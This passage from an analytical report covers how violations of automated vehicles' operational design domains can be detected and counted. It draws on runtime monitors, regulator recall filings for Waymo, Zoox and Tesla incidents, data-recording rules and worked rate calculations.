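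The study of five openpilot versions also analyzes image sequences, because a wrong output has to persist before it affects the car. A 45-degree disagreement in one image may vanish in the next, before the steering wheel has moved far. To find out whether longer violations are more dangerous, an analyst therefore has to group both violations and failures over time. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) groups alerts in a similar way, counting several alerts about the same situation in successive radar samples as one detection.

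### Recording only unfamiliar traffic

Some conditions depend on how vehicles are placed relative to each other, which a caption describes only loosely. *Towards Runtime Detection of Novel Traffic Situations* (Saxena, Grundt and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from the German Aerospace Center that checks such arrangements with formal logic. The method is meant to save storage, because a test vehicle with cameras, radar and lidar produces about 5 GB of data per second, or 18 TB per hour, and much of it shows traffic the developers have already seen.

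Experts write a catalogue of known traffic situations, each as a set of logical conditions on the positions and attributes of the road users. With σ as the current situation and TC as the catalogue, the rule is

σ is novel ⇔ σ satisfies no specification S in TC

The vehicle starts recording when the situation no longer matches the catalogue and stops when it matches again. In the team's example, the catalogue is empty on the first day, so the vehicle records everything. The experts then add three situations on a two-lane motorway: the car in the left lane, the car in the right lane with no other car in range, and the car with another one at least 50 m behind it in the left lane. The vehicle no longer records these situations.

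The method needs no training data, and a person can see why the monitor classed a situation as known, but the formulas must be correct. As printed, the formula for the car alone in the right lane uses the boundaries of the left lane, so it would match a car alone in the left lane. This may be a misprint, but the same mistake in a monitor would make it keep recording one familiar situation and discard another. The team has so far tested the method on runs in the CARLA driving simulator and plans to try larger simulated and real datasets.

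Saxena and colleagues treat the catalogue as a description of the ODD, but a novel situation isn't always an ODD violation. Three cars side by side on a three-lane motorway may meet every condition in a written ODD and still match nothing in a short catalogue. The catalogue can also miss a violation, because it describes one moment at a time. A car that cuts in, brakes and cuts out again may pass only through known situations, but in an order nobody has seen. The team leaves such sequences to future work.

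Unlike isolated images, these recordings have a beginning and an end, so each could serve as an episode. But if the vehicle stores data only in novel situations, an analyst can't calculate how often the system fails in known ones for comparison. The vehicle could keep the monitor's output for every second, which takes almost no space, along with the full sensor data for a random sample of known situations. An analyst could then use the monitor's output to count the hours on each side of the boundary and the sample to estimate the failure rate in known traffic.

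## Recalls, investigations and incident reports from vehicles on public roads

People outside the companies rarely see the logs or the full ODD of a vehicle in commercial service, so they depend on recall filings, crash reports, investigators' reports and disengagement reports. These records usually exist because something went wrong. They can help show that a vehicle left its ODD on a particular day, but they don't show how often vehicles leave it without trouble.

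In the US, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The report describes the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. When a robotaxi company recalls its own fleet, the remedy may be new software or new limits on where the cars can drive.

NHTSA also requires companies to report certain crashes that happen while an automated driving or driver assistance system is on, or shortly after it turns off. The form includes a question about whether the vehicle was within its ODD, but NHTSA has let companies claim confidentiality for the answer, the software version and the description of the crash. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identify three fatal US crashes for which the federal filings list Tesla's Autopilot or Full Self-Driving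 (FSD) as engaged. They also ask how much the public can learn from redacted records.

Sometimes outsiders don't know whether the system was on. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he was asleep with FSD engaged. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, investigators had not independently confirmed his account, but the car's logs could show what the system was doing.

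California's disengagement reports count the times a test vehicle left autonomous mode because the technology failed or because the test driver had to take over for safety. This count can include events that weren't ODD violations, such as a driver taking over just before a flooded road, and it can omit what may be a violation, such as a car driving into the water by itself. The annual reports cover only testing, so they leave out commercial driverless trips, and a company can lower its count by testing on easier roads.

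### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on a motorway but can prompt the driver to take over. The car must have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which records when the lane keeping system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency or minimum risk manoeuvre, or detects a collision or severe failure. Each entry has a date and time, and investigators must be able to identify the software version.

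The regulation doesn't list an ODD exit as a separate entry. The closest equivalent is a request to take over because of a "planned event", such as the end of the motorway, or an "unplanned event", such as roadworks or bad weather. An analyst can count these requests but can't tell snow from roadworks, because they share a reason code. If the car fails to detect the snow, it makes no request and the exit isn't recorded.

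EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to report certain in-service occurrences to authorities, including operation outside the ODD and failure to reach a minimal risk condition when one was necessary. Manufacturers can report only the occurrences they detect.

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that manufacturers will have to monitor performance continuously and vehicles will have to record and store safety-relevant data. The rules do not cover driver assistance. Officials expect them to enter into force in January 2027, so they would not apply to incidents in 2026. The US voted for a parallel set of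 rules under a separate agreement that doesn't oblige countries to recognise each other's approvals.

Recording limits in the new rules could affect an ODD analysis. GlobalAutoRegs' *Correction to the DSSAD annex in the draft UNR submission* (2026) summarises an April proposal to require camera images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the forum's working party changed the recording specifications again before the final version, which became UN Regulation 185. The adopted interval may therefore differ.

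Fourteen seconds of images may be enough to reconstruct a collision, but an ODD violation can start much earlier. For example, a car might drive for three minutes in rain that its ODD excludes and then hit another car. If the collision is the trigger, the images cover only the last 7 seconds of those three minutes. An analyst would need the car's position and weather records from another source to find where the violation began.

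### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross but continued at reduced speed. The water washed it into Salado Creek, as Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) describes, and crews recovered it four days later.

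Waymo responded the same day by restricting its cars at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. On 24 April its safety board decided on a recall of 3,791 vehicles. This is the size of the affected fleet, not the number of cars that entered floodwater.

The interim remedy narrowed what Waymo calls the "approved scope of operation" through weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and NHTSA's reply of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required an amended report describing it.

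Waymo also suspended passenger service in San Antonio, its longest pause there up to that point. By mid-May its cars were driving in the city without riders, and Texas Public Radio reported that service would probably resume that week.

The recall report's chronology lists only one flood encounter, so an analyst who used it to count such encounters would miss others. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) mentions an empty Waymo that crews had to pull from high water in San Antonio on 4 April, and cars that stalled on a flooded street in Austin. The recall concerns only higher-speed roads, which may explain why the chronology omits these incidents.

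Whether the car violated its ODD on 20 April depends on how Waymo had written the scope that was in force that day. There are at least three possibilities:

| Scope in force before the incident | Classification |
|---|---|
| It excluded that road during a flood warning, and a warning was already in effect | The violation began with the warning or when the car reached the road, whichever came later |
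| It allowed the road but excluded driving through deep water | The violation began when the car entered the water |
| It allowed the road and required the car to stop for deep water | The car was inside its ODD and mishandled a hazard |

The recall report fits the third possibility best. Waymo excluded "additional" operating conditions after the incident, which suggests that the earlier scope allowed the car on that road in that weather. The report also describes the defect as slowing without stopping, which is a fault in the car's response. But the report doesn't include the earlier scope, so the second possibility remains open. In either case, the car detected the water and did not reach a safe state, so it would fail the exit-response check if the water lay outside its ODD.

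To settle the classification, an analyst would need the scope in force when the car set out and any updates it received on the way. Outside records can supply some of the weather data. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area that day and that rain gauges and storm reports confirmed that water rose rapidly in low-lying areas. The analyst would have to compare the warnings' times and boundaries with the car's route, because a warning for another part of the city would not put this road outside the scope.

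The log could also show why the car failed to stop. Suppose it was travelling at 40 mph, or about 18 m/s, and could brake at 4 m/s² on the wet road. Once the brakes took effect, it would need 18² ÷ (2 × 4), or roughly 40 m, to stop. If the car first classified the water as possibly too deep from 80 m away, it had room to stop and the decision to continue was at fault. If it did so from 20 m away, it detected the water too late to stop in front of it. Waymo's short description fits both cases, but they would need different fixes.

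### Construction zones and smoke

In June 2026, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles because its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in Phoenix, where cars drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo says it also considered events beyond these 13.

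Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A log can show which happened. If the car's recorded output contains no construction zone, perception failed. If the output contains the zone but the planned path still crosses the cones, the planning software made the wrong choice.

The report does not establish that these zones were outside Waymo's ODD. The remedy helps the cars recognise construction zones and slow down when they may be in one, so Waymo expects them to handle at least some accidental entries. The company also changed its operations so that the cars enter fewer planned zones.

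Comparing the road authority's schedule of planned ramp closures with the positions of the whole fleet would give the analyst an independent way to find cars that drove into a closed zone without recognising it. The schedule may contain errors. If a crew reopened a ramp two hours early, cars that used it afterwards would appear as false entries, so someone would have to check the camera images.

On 20 June 2026, an empty car from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving car company, met heavy smoke that hid a fire scene with no cones around it. The car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it back out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Quartz (2026) places the incident in Las Vegas.

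Zoox notified NHTSA on 25 June because the exemption programme it operates under required it to. In July it recalled all 105 vehicles with the affected software, a week after the top US vehicle safety official warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers (Reuters, *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke*, 2026).

Zoox reviewed its operations and concluded that this was the only event of its kind. That conclusion is only as reliable as the search behind it, and Zoox doesn't explain in its filing how it searched. The defect is that the software may not detect heavy smoke, so a search of the logs for earlier smoke detections would miss events where the software failed to detect it. Running a new detector on stored camera images or comparing the cars' routes with the fire department's call records would be better.

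The filing mentions that Zoox's cars already had measures to avoid driving near active fires and could already detect smoke. If the written ODD excluded heavy smoke, the car left its ODD without detecting that it had; otherwise, it failed to respond to a hazard inside its ODD. The car's movements were the same in either case.

### Tesla and the limits of driver assistance

Tesla's systems also raise the question of who has to keep the car inside its ODD. They only assist the driver, so a person must supervise the car at all times. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but can't order a recall, examined this question after a fatal crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, in which a Model 3 on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing the highway.

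Tesla had designed Autopilot for limited-access highways, which have no cross traffic, but the car allowed the driver to use it elsewhere. The NTSB named Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for as a contributing factor, and criticised NHTSA for having no method of checking such limits. The driver had also failed to react to the lorry. After an earlier fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that manufacturers restrict these systems to suitable conditions.

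Tesla replied that ODD limits do not apply to driver assistance because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use the system. This argument is consistent with the driver's legal duty to supervise, but it is weaker as a safety argument. A driver can use the system for months on a road it was not designed for before anything goes wrong, and may take the uneventful trips as evidence that the road is suitable.

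NHTSA began investigating Teslas that hit parked emergency vehicles in 2021. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million vehicles to add alerts and checks on driver attention. The recall added further checks when drivers used Autosteer away from limited-access highways, but did not restrict Autosteer to those highways.

The current investigation, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. FSD relies on cameras, and Tesla developed a "degradation detection system" to recognise when visibility is too poor for them. This system is in effect an online monitor for one ODD condition. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not recognise the loss of visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in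 which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla told NHTSA that an updated detection system might have affected three of the nine incidents had it been installed at the time, though an earlier alert helps only if the driver has time to react. NHTSA warns that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more than nine incidents. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a deeper stage of investigation. According to Digital Trends, the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

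In July, the regulator asked Tesla for much of the evidence that outsiders lack. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) includes:

- logs, video, the software version and the time of the last visibility alert for each crash
- the delay between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it and the driver receiving an alert
- true and false positives and negatives for two versions of the visibility detector
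- monthly mileage by driving mode since July 2024

An analyst could calculate the detector's sensitivity and specificity from the error counts. NHTSA also asked how Tesla's attempts to reduce unnecessary braking affected missed detections, since a higher alarm threshold can reduce false alarms but increase missed detections.

The mileage figures would not be enough to compare crash rates in good and poor visibility, because the request doesn't break the miles down by visibility. Suppose FSD had 100 reportable crashes, nine of them in poor visibility, over a billion miles. If 1 per cent of the miles were in poor visibility, the crash rate there would be about ten times the rate in other conditions (9 crashes in 10 million miles, compared with 91 in 990 million). If 9 per cent were in poor visibility, the two rates would be equal.

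Which crashes are included also depends on definitions. NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time from 15 seconds before the crash began until it ended. It excludes conditions that the car can clear, such as ordinary rain that the wipers remove. A crash 20 seconds after the system switched off because of fog would not count, although it might well belong in a study of how drivers cope after an ODD exit.

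In the request, NHTSA also quotes Tesla's public claims about FSD, including one that it "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions", and asks whether such claims are consistent with what the system can do. Tesla's manuals list limits, although vaguely. An analyst might find many violations by checking the logs against the manuals, but would find hardly any by checking them against the advertising.

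### School buses and conduct inside the domain

Waymo's December 2025 recall involved a fault that an ODD monitor would probably not report. In some circumstances, its cars stopped or began to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted the arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

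A school bus on a city street is normal traffic, and nothing in the filing suggests that Waymo had excluded school buses from the operational design domain. The cars began to respond correctly to the bus but didn't wait long enough. A check of weather, road type and speed could find no violation at any point in the encounter. To find similar cases, an analyst would check the log against a rule of conduct, such as "once the car has stopped for the bus, it stays stopped until the lights are off and the arm is in".

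These cases belong in the failure rate inside the ODD. Leaving them out would make driving inside the ODD look safer than it is and exaggerate the difference from driving outside it. Waymo could in theory have put these cases outside the ODD by banning its cars from streets near schools at certain hours, but it had already updated the affected vehicles' software.

### Redrawing the domain after an incident

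Waymo had a good reason to narrow its scope on the day of the flood, because it could apply weather limits to the whole fleet within hours, while a software change that makes cars stop for water takes longer to develop and test. Sending cars into the same conditions until the software was ready would have been an avoidable risk. Waymo called the problem "an area of improvement" in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

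A critic can object that narrowing the ODD doesn't repair the car. If a burst water main floods a fast road on a dry day, the weather limits don't apply, and a car with the old software may again slow down and drive into the water. The company may also later describe the April incident as outside its ODD, which would be true under the new limits even if the car was inside the ODD at the time. Anyone who counted only failures inside the current ODD would then leave out the incident.

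Both descriptions can be accurate. A narrower domain is a reasonable interim measure if the company still records the incident as a failure under the old domain and repairs the fault. Waymo did both to some extent in its recall, treating the cars' earlier behaviour as a defect and promising a final remedy. NHTSA also demanded an amended report, so the weather limits could not close the matter.

Critics have more reason for concern if a company changes its ODD without a public filing. Outsiders would then see fewer failures inside the domain and could not tell whether the cars had improved or the domain had shrunk. They could tell if the company published the date of each change, the conditions it added or removed, and the hours of service it affected.

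### Which version to score a log against

Scoring a log against the ODD version in force at the time shows whether the company kept to its own limits. Scoring it against the new version shows how much earlier driving the new limits would have prevented. Suppose a fleet drives 10,000 hours in April and again in May, and from 1 May its ODD excludes roads under a flood warning:

| | April | May |
|---|---|---|
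| Hours on roads under a flood warning | 300 | 20 |
| Hours outside the ODD in force at the time | 0 | 20 |
| Hours outside the old ODD | 0 | 0 |
| Hours outside the new ODD | 300 | 20 |
| Entries into floodwater | 4 | 0 |

Violations rose from zero to 20 hours when judged by the version of the operational design domain in force at the time, but fell from 300 to 20 hours when judged by the new version throughout. The rise shows that some cars did not leave in time after a warning, and the fall shows that the fleet spent far less time in risky places.

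If three of the four April entries happened during the 300 warning hours, the rate there was one per 100 hours, compared with one per 9,700 hours elsewhere. But the company chose the new limit after seeing those entries, so only the May logs can test it, and they cover just 20 hours outside the limit. At April's rate, the analyst would expect only 0.2 entries in that time and can conclude very little from seeing none. It also takes longer to find out from ordinary service whether the limit is in the right place if the fleet obeys it well.

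The date of a log may not be enough to identify which version of the ODD applied. Waymo narrowed its operating scope on 20 April after the incident, so logs from the morning and evening of that day may need to be checked against different versions. The software version number may not help either, because Waymo made the change through weather controls and maps. The recall report defines the recalled product as the driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026", which treats the scope as part of the product. A log should therefore record the versions of the ODD, the map and any temporary restrictions, and when each took effect on that car.

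### No published fleet rate

No company or regulator appears to have published a fleet-wide rate of ODD exits. Private robotaxi fleets in the US and China reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by AFP. Waymo publishes comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers, based on 170 million miles, but these leave out ODD exits that don't end in a crash.

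The public numbers don't show the risk per encounter with a freeway construction zone. Waymo's construction-zone filing lists 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May 2026. Waymo reports half a million trips a week, so the fleet made about 2.7 million trips in that time, which is roughly one listed entry per 200,000 trips. The true number of entries is probably higher, because the filing mentions other events. The risk per encounter could also be far higher than this rate suggests, because most trips may have gone nowhere near such a zone and Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the period.

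The 13 entries also fell on only three dates. Cars in a fleet share software and maps, so several can enter the same unrecognised closure in one night. An analyst with the logs could count the closures the fleet encountered, calculate the share that at least one car entered, and report the number of cars separately.
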